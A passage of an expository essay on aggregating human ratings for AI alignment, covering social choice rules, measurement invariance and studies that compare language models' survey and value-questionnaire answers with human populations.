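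Ali and colleagues then trained models on different groups' ratings, and those trained on White participants' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants'. But a language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored both by the same standard. If the two groups mean different things by emotional awareness, a model that learned Black participants' standard perfectly could lose points for it. Two human experts largely agreed with GPT-4o-mini's judgements, but this doesn't show whose standard they shared. It would be fairer to have each group score the model trained on its own ratings.

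Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among the three or so people who rated each reply. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority view by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous cases by 0.039. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Keeping every rating triples the amount of training data, but the extra data can't fully explain the result, because averaging did almost as well with one label per reply.

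One reason may be that one very offended rater can outweigh two mildly unconcerned raters in an average, but not in a majority vote. This is useful for detecting toxic replies but risky when raters use the rating scale differently.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Suppose 100 people rate two policies for an AI assistant on a slider from 1 to 5. Under policy X, the assistant asks permission each time it stores personal information. Under policy Y, it stores the information automatically and lets users delete it later.

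| | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 5 | 1 | X |
| 60 people | 2.5 | 3.5 | Y |
| Average of all 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 | X |

Policy X's average score is one point higher than Policy Y's, although 60% of people prefer Y. The 40% who prefer X score it 4 points above Y, while the 60% score Y 1 point above X, so each person who prefers X has four times as much influence on the difference in averages.

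One explanation is that the sixty avoid extreme answers. If they feel as strongly as the forty, their ratings should be 1 for X and 5 for Y. The averages would then be 2.6 for X and 3.4 for Y, so X won only because of how people used the slider. The other explanation is that the sixty don't care much. Then X deserves to win under any rule that gives weight to strong preferences. Nobody can tell from these ratings alone which explanation is true.

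The result depends on how much a point is worth in each group. The forty contribute 40 × 4 = 160 points for policy X, and the sixty contribute 60 × 1 = 60 points for policy Y. Policy Y would win if one point from the sixty were worth more than 160/60, or about 2.7, points from the forty.

A longer questionnaire may help less than it seems. If one group's answers to every item vary a quarter as much as another's, a factor model can fit this as less variation in concern, with equal loadings in both groups. Asking the sixty respondents about unrelated subjects would help more. If they also rate their favourite and least favourite foods at 3.5 and 2.5, they probably avoid extreme ratings in general.

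*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) makes a similar point about ratings of computer-generated text. Averaging the ratings assumes that each rater sees the steps between the numbers as equally large, which researchers can't verify. One system can also get the higher average even when people prefer the other.

### Which rules need a common scale

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has dealt with this problem for decades. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, shows that no rule based only on people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The group must follow any unanimous preference, its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person can always get their way.

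Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising escape is to use richer information, including comparisons of well-being between people. Even precise-looking ratings provide that information only if people use the numbers in the same way.

| Rule | Choice in the example | What it assumes about different people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Y | Nothing beyond each person's order |
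| Highest average | X | A one-point gap is equally important for everyone |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | X | The same number means the same level for everyone |

Generous raters don't distort a comparison of average ratings as long as everyone rates every option, because someone who adds a point to both X and Y doesn't change the gap between them. But when different people rate different replies, as in the study by Ali and colleagues, a generous rater raises the averages of only the replies they happened to see, which can distort the comparison.

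Sorensen and colleagues propose "jury" benchmarks, in which a chosen group of people each rate a reply and a welfare function combines their ratings. They present functions ranging from the plain average to the outcome for the worst-off person, and acknowledge that people's reported values may not share a scale. Giving more weight to the worst-off doesn't solve this problem. In the example, X leaves the worst-off people at 2.5 and Y leaves them at 1. But if the sixty avoid the ends of the scale, their 2.5 may be as bad as the forty's 1, in which case the two policies are tied.

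A majority vote avoids these problems by leaving out how strongly people feel, which can be a serious loss. The forty might, like many of the women interviewed in South Asia, share their phones with relatives who look through them. Policy Y would then put the forty in danger so that the other sixty could do less tapping.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of people rank three policies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever policy a developer chooses, a majority prefers one of the others to it.

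A Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, avoids such cycles, but its result depends on which options are listed. With only X and Y in the example, Y wins by 60 points to 40. Adding three more policies reverses this result if the forty who prefer X rank them between X and Y and the sixty who prefer Y rank them below both. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, X then wins by 340 points to 240, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

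Another method rescales each person's ratings so that their favourite option gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, then adds up the rescaled ratings. This removes the effect of some people avoiding the ends of the scale, and in the example it makes Y the winner by 60 to 40. But it also removes from the scores any real difference in how much people care.

It is debatable whether methods like these avoid comparing people at all. The Borda count compares them by treating a one-place difference in one person's ranking as equal in worth to a one-place difference in anyone else's. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, defends a revised version of the old claim that comparisons between people are necessary, while accepting that the narrow version is false.

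### Choosing a target when the scores are not comparable

A developer could let each country define its own constructs instead of looking for a common scale. Researchers in India would write a fairness questionnaire that includes quotas, researchers in Germany would write a different one, and the developer would use local data to train or steer a model for each country. This approach doesn't require invariance across countries, and the Indian questionnaire can measure what people in India mean by fairness.

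But fully local constructs can't be compared across populations. If "fairness" in India and "fairness" in Germany are two different things, nobody can say that a model serves Indians' sense of fairness worse than Germans', or work out a compromise for a system that both countries use. There is also no obvious point at which to stop dividing populations. Liberal and conservative Americans may mean different things by fairness, so each group would need its own construct, and eventually each person would.

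The objection is strong against comparing scores, but people can often negotiate without a shared construct. An Indian and a German negotiator could both accept a rule that every rejected loan applicant gets a human review, the first because it protects lower castes and the second because it respects individual rights. They would be comparing policies instead of levels of fairness. Scores become important again if someone asks which side gave up more and deserves a concession elsewhere, because answering that requires comparing how strong each side's preferences are.

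Concrete cases are therefore a promising basis for a target. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected answers to more than 6,000 questions about specific situations from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with responses to standard values questionnaires. The questionnaire responses poorly predicted which values people put first in the situations, and a person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A developer who trained a model only on questionnaire scores would miss how people's priorities depend on the situation.

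Cases have drawbacks too. People can give the same advice for different reasons, so Yao and colleagues recommend asking directly which value took priority. Otherwise a model may learn the right answer to one case and apply the wrong principle to the next. Their selection of cases also favours disagreement, because participants answered a question only if they rated it at least 4 on each of importance, realism and how much their culture's response would differ from others'. This is a sensible way to find revealing cases, but the resulting dataset would exaggerate how much the four societies disagree in general. A community that avoids high ratings would also reject more cases under this cutoff.

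Deliberation deals with differences in meaning more directly. An Indian participant can explain that fair lending includes quotas, and a German participant can reply to that instead of to the word "fair". Sorensen and colleagues cite a language model that DeepMind trained to write consensus statements. People preferred these statements to any written by an individual. A consensus doesn't need a common rating scale, because each person judges only whether they can accept the statement.

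However, participants may change their minds during the discussion, so the result can't be used to estimate what the wider population thinks. They may also accept a bland statement because it avoids the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a system built for consensus preserves the range of opinions.

Matching a single population's answers avoids nearly all the measurement problems, but it isn't always a good target. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that inequality shapes the distribution of opinions, so a model that copies the distribution may repeat existing exclusions. In the Indian household surveys where men answered on women's behalf, a perfect match would reproduce the men's answers as if they were the women's. Developers also have to decide which population to match, and opinions change over time. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* treats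 measurement, aggregation and legitimacy as separate parts of the problem, so a survey with perfect invariance would solve only the measurement part.

Developers should report uncertainty whatever the target. Wu and Bodhwani recommend giving the number of people in each group and repeating the analysis with other reasonable weights or groupings. For a pooled target, developers should also report whether the result holds under different assumptions about the scale. In the privacy example, they could say that X wins unless a point from the sixty is worth more than about 2.7 points from the forty. They could then try to find out whether it is, or offer both policies and let users choose.

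Someone still has to set the default when the ratings can't show which policy people want more, and it makes sense to consider which mistake is easier to undo. If X is the wrong default, the sixty have to dismiss some extra requests until they change the setting. If Y is the wrong default, a relative may already have read what the assistant stored.

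## Giving the same questionnaire to people and to language models

To find out whose opinions a model resembles, researchers usually put survey questions to it and measure how far its answers are from people's. Wightman and colleagues use a simple version of this measure. For one question,

A = 1 − |aₚ − aₘ| / R

where aₚ is a person's answer, aₘ is the model's answer and R is the number of options on the scale. If someone answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaging over all the questions gives an alignment score for that person, and averaging over people gives one for a country or any other group.

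Using this score only to describe answers doesn't require measurement invariance. But researchers who take a high score to mean that the model and the people have similar values are treating the model as another group of respondents, so a 4 from the model has to mean the same as a 4 from a person. Suppose people in one country average 4.2 on each item of the invented fairness scale, and a model also averages 4.2 because it gives that answer to any statement. The distance between their answers is then zero. Adding a fourth item, "Companies should be free to use AI without checking it for bias," would expose the problem, because people might average 1.8 while the model would still average 4.2.

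Real models have shown a milder form of this tendency. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test in which three models tended to agree with both personality items and their reversed versions, with a bias of up to 1.5 points. It also cites differences of 5% to 20% between a model's scores on translations of the same item.

### Ten models and the European Social Survey

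In August 2026, Wightman and colleagues compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. One Mistral model counted as two of the ten because it ran with two levels of reasoning. They asked each model 47 questions from the European Social Survey in English, 20 times each, and used its most common answer to each question.

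Average alignment ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09 when averaged over the models. Richer, more educated and less religious people tended to score higher.

Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individuals' alignment scores, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. That was about as much as 15 social characteristics combined, or more. On the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory, country explained much less for six of the ten models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media.

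The share explained by country also includes any effects of translation and answering habits, since Bulgarians read the questions in Bulgarian and the models read them in English. Wightman and colleagues discuss invariance only between countries. They cite earlier work, including the 20-country test by Davidov and colleagues, as a sign that the concepts are stable enough across Europe. That seems too generous, because the intercepts differed in Davidov's test and the alignment score uses raw answers. They assumed invariance between people and models, which a single majority answer per question from each model would not have been enough to test.

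The score also favours models that choose the middle of the scale. Suppose people's answers to a five-point question are spread evenly from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 3 would score 0.76. A model that gave each answer exactly as often as people do would score only 0.68, although that would be the perfect result for distributional pluralism. The two models with the highest overall alignment, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, are also the two that Wightman and colleagues describe as tending towards the midpoint, so the ranking of models is less secure than the main patterns in the differences between groups. Wightman and colleagues checked whether people's own use of extreme answers could explain those patterns and concluded that it could not.

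The comparison also omits eight questions that at least one model did not answer. Most were about controversial topics or specific institutions, where models and people may differ most.

### Changing the format of the question

Wightman and colleagues asked the models each question in only one format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the format matters. They put 180 opinion questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411, all of which newer models have since replaced. They reversed the order of the answer options, and separately varied whether the model replied with an option's number or its text.

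Neither change alters the question's meaning. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A model's answers could seem to move from one country's opinions to another's because "very important" was listed last instead of first.

Khan and colleagues' result is a good reason to distrust a model's cultural score when it comes from a single format. It doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because people are also sensitive to the order of options, and the study did not test people with both orders.

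They also had models judge 600 pairs of job application letters. The two letters in each pair had tones from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating greatly changed preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (0.77, for ratings between −1 and 1) but barely changed preferences about hierarchy (0.02). This is weaker evidence of instability than the results from reversing the options, because someone who has to give reasons may sensibly reach a different judgement.

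The clearest example concerns the value of human lives. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries, and reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

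They conclude that forcing a choice can create apparent preferences. Forcing a choice could also reveal a weak preference that the neutral option hides, as with a voter who calls two candidates equally good but always votes for the same one. The two formats would put GPT-4o at very different distances from a population that favours some countries, and neither format is obviously right.

Prompts that told the models to answer as people from a given country did not solve the problem. With one published prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's average would still have been a better guide to a given country's opinions than a model imitating that country.

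More recent models can still answer inconsistently when the wording stays the same. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs for 77% of the questions it answered, but DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15%.

### Asking in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese

If a model learned opinions along with languages, a question in Danish might produce answers closer to Danish opinion. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this with three of Google's Gemma 2 models and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people about a topic and to write the people's replies. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and didn't name a country. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share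 in favour with real survey results.

Gemma models with better language skills matched local opinion more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English; the relationship was close to zero in Danish, positive but not significant in Portuguese, and negative in Dutch. With only three models in each family, one unusual model could easily change these results.

In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion. In Danish, three were closer to American than to Danish opinion, and in Portuguese, none was closer to American opinion than to opinion in Portuguese-speaking countries. A model's fluency in a language is evidently a poor guide to whether it reflects local opinion.

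The highest correlation between any model and a population was about 0.4, whereas most pairs of countries in the survey correlated between 0.7 and 0.95. But much of that difference could be noise. Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency across repeated questions predicted its match with people better than its language skills did. If two runs of a model correlated at 0.3 and two samples of the same population at 0.75, for example, the expected correlation between the model and the population would be only √(0.3 × 0.75), or about 0.47, even if their underlying opinions matched perfectly. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of different values when the model's answers are noisy.

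Uneven labelling could add to the problem, for example if GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised support for an idea less reliably in Danish than in English.

### Whether the answers have a human structure

The first step in testing invariance between people and language models would be the configural step, which tests whether the same items group together in both. A factor model needs differences between respondents, and it isn't clear what counts as a respondent when there is only one language model. Giving that model the questionnaire 400 times is a bit like giving it to one person 400 times. The answers may vary, but not necessarily in the way that answers from 400 people would.

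Researchers have tried several substitutes for a population of human respondents. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) used repeated runs of each model and compared their answers with those of 365 people in the United Kingdom. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) also had models answer as different imaginary people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) treated 50 different models as the respondents.

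| Study | Models | Questionnaires | Human structure found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peereboom and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Two on personality | No |
| Rozen and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models | Schwartz's 57 items | Depended on the prompt |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 45, including values and moral foundations | Not tested directly, but one dimension ran through most questionnaires |

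Peereboom and colleagues could not begin the invariance test. On the first questionnaire, the factor model used for people gave impossible estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, including correlations above 1, and the software found no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave some items the same answer in every run, so those items had no variation to analyse. All three language models' answers to the second questionnaire were unsuitable for factor analysis. The factor model for the first questionnaire also fit people's answers poorly, with a CFI of only 0.75, so the problem was not only with the language models. But when the researchers looked for other groupings of items, people's answers came close to the expected factors, while the first factor for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items.

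None of this would have been visible from average scores alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its score probably didn't measure cruelty, because its runs with higher cruelty scores also had higher scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40, compared with −0.33 among people).

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' answers did not reproduce the five personality factors seen in people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews evidence that questionnaires about values have similar problems, although values inferred from models' free text largely reproduced the circular arrangement of values in Schwartz's theory.

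Rozen and colleagues got the most favourable results. Many combinations of model and prompt ranked Schwartz's 19 values much as people do, with correlations above 0.8. They also compared how the values relate to one another by drawing maps that placed correlated values close together, then measuring the misfit between the human and model maps, where 0 is a perfect match. The misfit was between 0.42 and 0.92 with a plain prompt, and between 0.10 and 0.23 when they instructed the model in each run to answer as someone with a particular priority, such as protecting nature.

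The instruction mentioned only one value, but the models adjusted the other 18 roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. This is good evidence that they had learned which values tend to go together in people. It doesn't show that a model has a coherent set of values when nobody assigns it a character. Knowing how human values go together might be enough for a developer who wants to simulate varied survey respondents, but not for one who wants to know what advice the model will give by default.

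The structure found in people's answers can appear even when nobody answers the questionnaire. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that numerical representations of the questionnaire's wording recovered Schwartz's dimensions about as well as human data did. A language model can treat two items alike just because they have similar meanings, so a model that passed the configural test might have learned what words about values mean without having anything like a person's priorities.

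In the most recent study, Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models across the 45 questionnaires. Models at one end more readily attributed feelings and bodily sensations to themselves and were less likely to give socially desirable answers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on this dimension, scoring 1.42 and −10.34, where the highest score was 8.05. A gap between two models on a values questionnaire could therefore partly reflect how readily each describes itself as having experiences.

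Plisiecki and colleagues did not give the questionnaires to people, so their study does not replicate the earlier factor tests. Their interpretation of the dimension is also partial, because six properties of the items, including social desirability and references to inner life, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to it.

### Sorting 140 statements

A Q-sort avoids some of these problems by making respondents put statements in order. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 35 people and 12 models the same 140 statements about moral values. The people sorted them into nine columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight in the top column and eight in the bottom. The models ranked all 140 statements, and a program then assigned them to columns by rank.

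Like other rankings, a Q-sort removes the effect of agreeing with everything or staying in the middle, but doesn't measure overall concern. People and models may still understand a statement differently.

Zheng and colleagues found three viewpoints in the people's answers, which they called "empathic protection," "civic decency" and "liberty and accountability." They then mapped the relations between statements for people and for each model, using models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The highest correlation between the people's map and a model's map was 0.37. When they compared the distances between pairs of statements, the highest correlation was 0.18.

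The low numbers are hard to interpret because the two kinds of map were built differently. The human map came from three typical orderings. Each model's map came from the differences between its ten runs, after subtracting its average ordering. A model that reproduced a typical human ordering perfectly in every run would therefore get no score. Two Qwen models got no score because their runs were too similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs were also extremely consistent (an average correlation of 0.997), and its map's match with the human map was only 0.07. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that stable answers need not resemble human ones. That is true in general, but the small differences between such similar runs may be mostly noise.

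In the same study, Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem with a simpler check, correlating each model's average ordering with the human viewpoint it matched best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities differed from people's by this measure too.

These correlations are much lower than those Rozen and colleagues found, probably in part because the tasks differ. Averaging several items for each of 19 broad values makes it easy to get the large contrasts right, such as ranking care for loved ones above power over others. Ranking 140 individual statements depends on many finer distinctions.

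Wording also mattered here. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average orderings under different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other. They ran each wording only three times, so the estimates are rough. But if a model's order of priorities changes this much with the instructions, a poor match with people may reflect the sorting task more than the model's values.

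A better comparison would treat people and models alike. Researchers could give the models several paraphrases of the questionnaire, average each model's orderings, and compare each average with individual people's orderings. They could then check whether a model's average differs more from a typical person's ordering than two people's orderings differ from each other.

### When the distance is small

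If a language model's answers come close to a country's on every question in a survey, a researcher can reasonably expect the same result when repeating the questions in the same format. To claim that the match holds in other formats, the researcher has to test the model with reordered options, paraphrases and reversed items.

A model can also match a population's answers to each question while misrepresenting how those answers are related. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) proposes comparing the correlations between questions as well as the answers to each one. In an invented example, half of a population supports loan quotas, half supports a right to appeal, and 45% support both. A model that simulates respondents could give the right 50% for each question but treat the two as unrelated, so that only 25% of its simulated people support both. Its distance on each question would be zero,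 but it would predict that half of quota supporters want a right to appeal, when 90% do.

If the correlations match too, the model probably simulates that population better. It might still have learned those correlations from text about people, as the embedding results suggest, and it might give quite different advice when it isn't asked to imitate anyone. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect substitute for values.

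To find out whether a model shares a population's concern for fairness, researchers should therefore also test how it handles a specific case. They could ask the model to review a bank's plan to use a lending system that nobody has checked for bias, without telling it that the test is about fairness. People from the population could then judge whether its advice takes the problem as seriously as they would. A model that agrees with the survey item about bias checks but approves the plan would be close to the population on the questionnaire and still fail this test.
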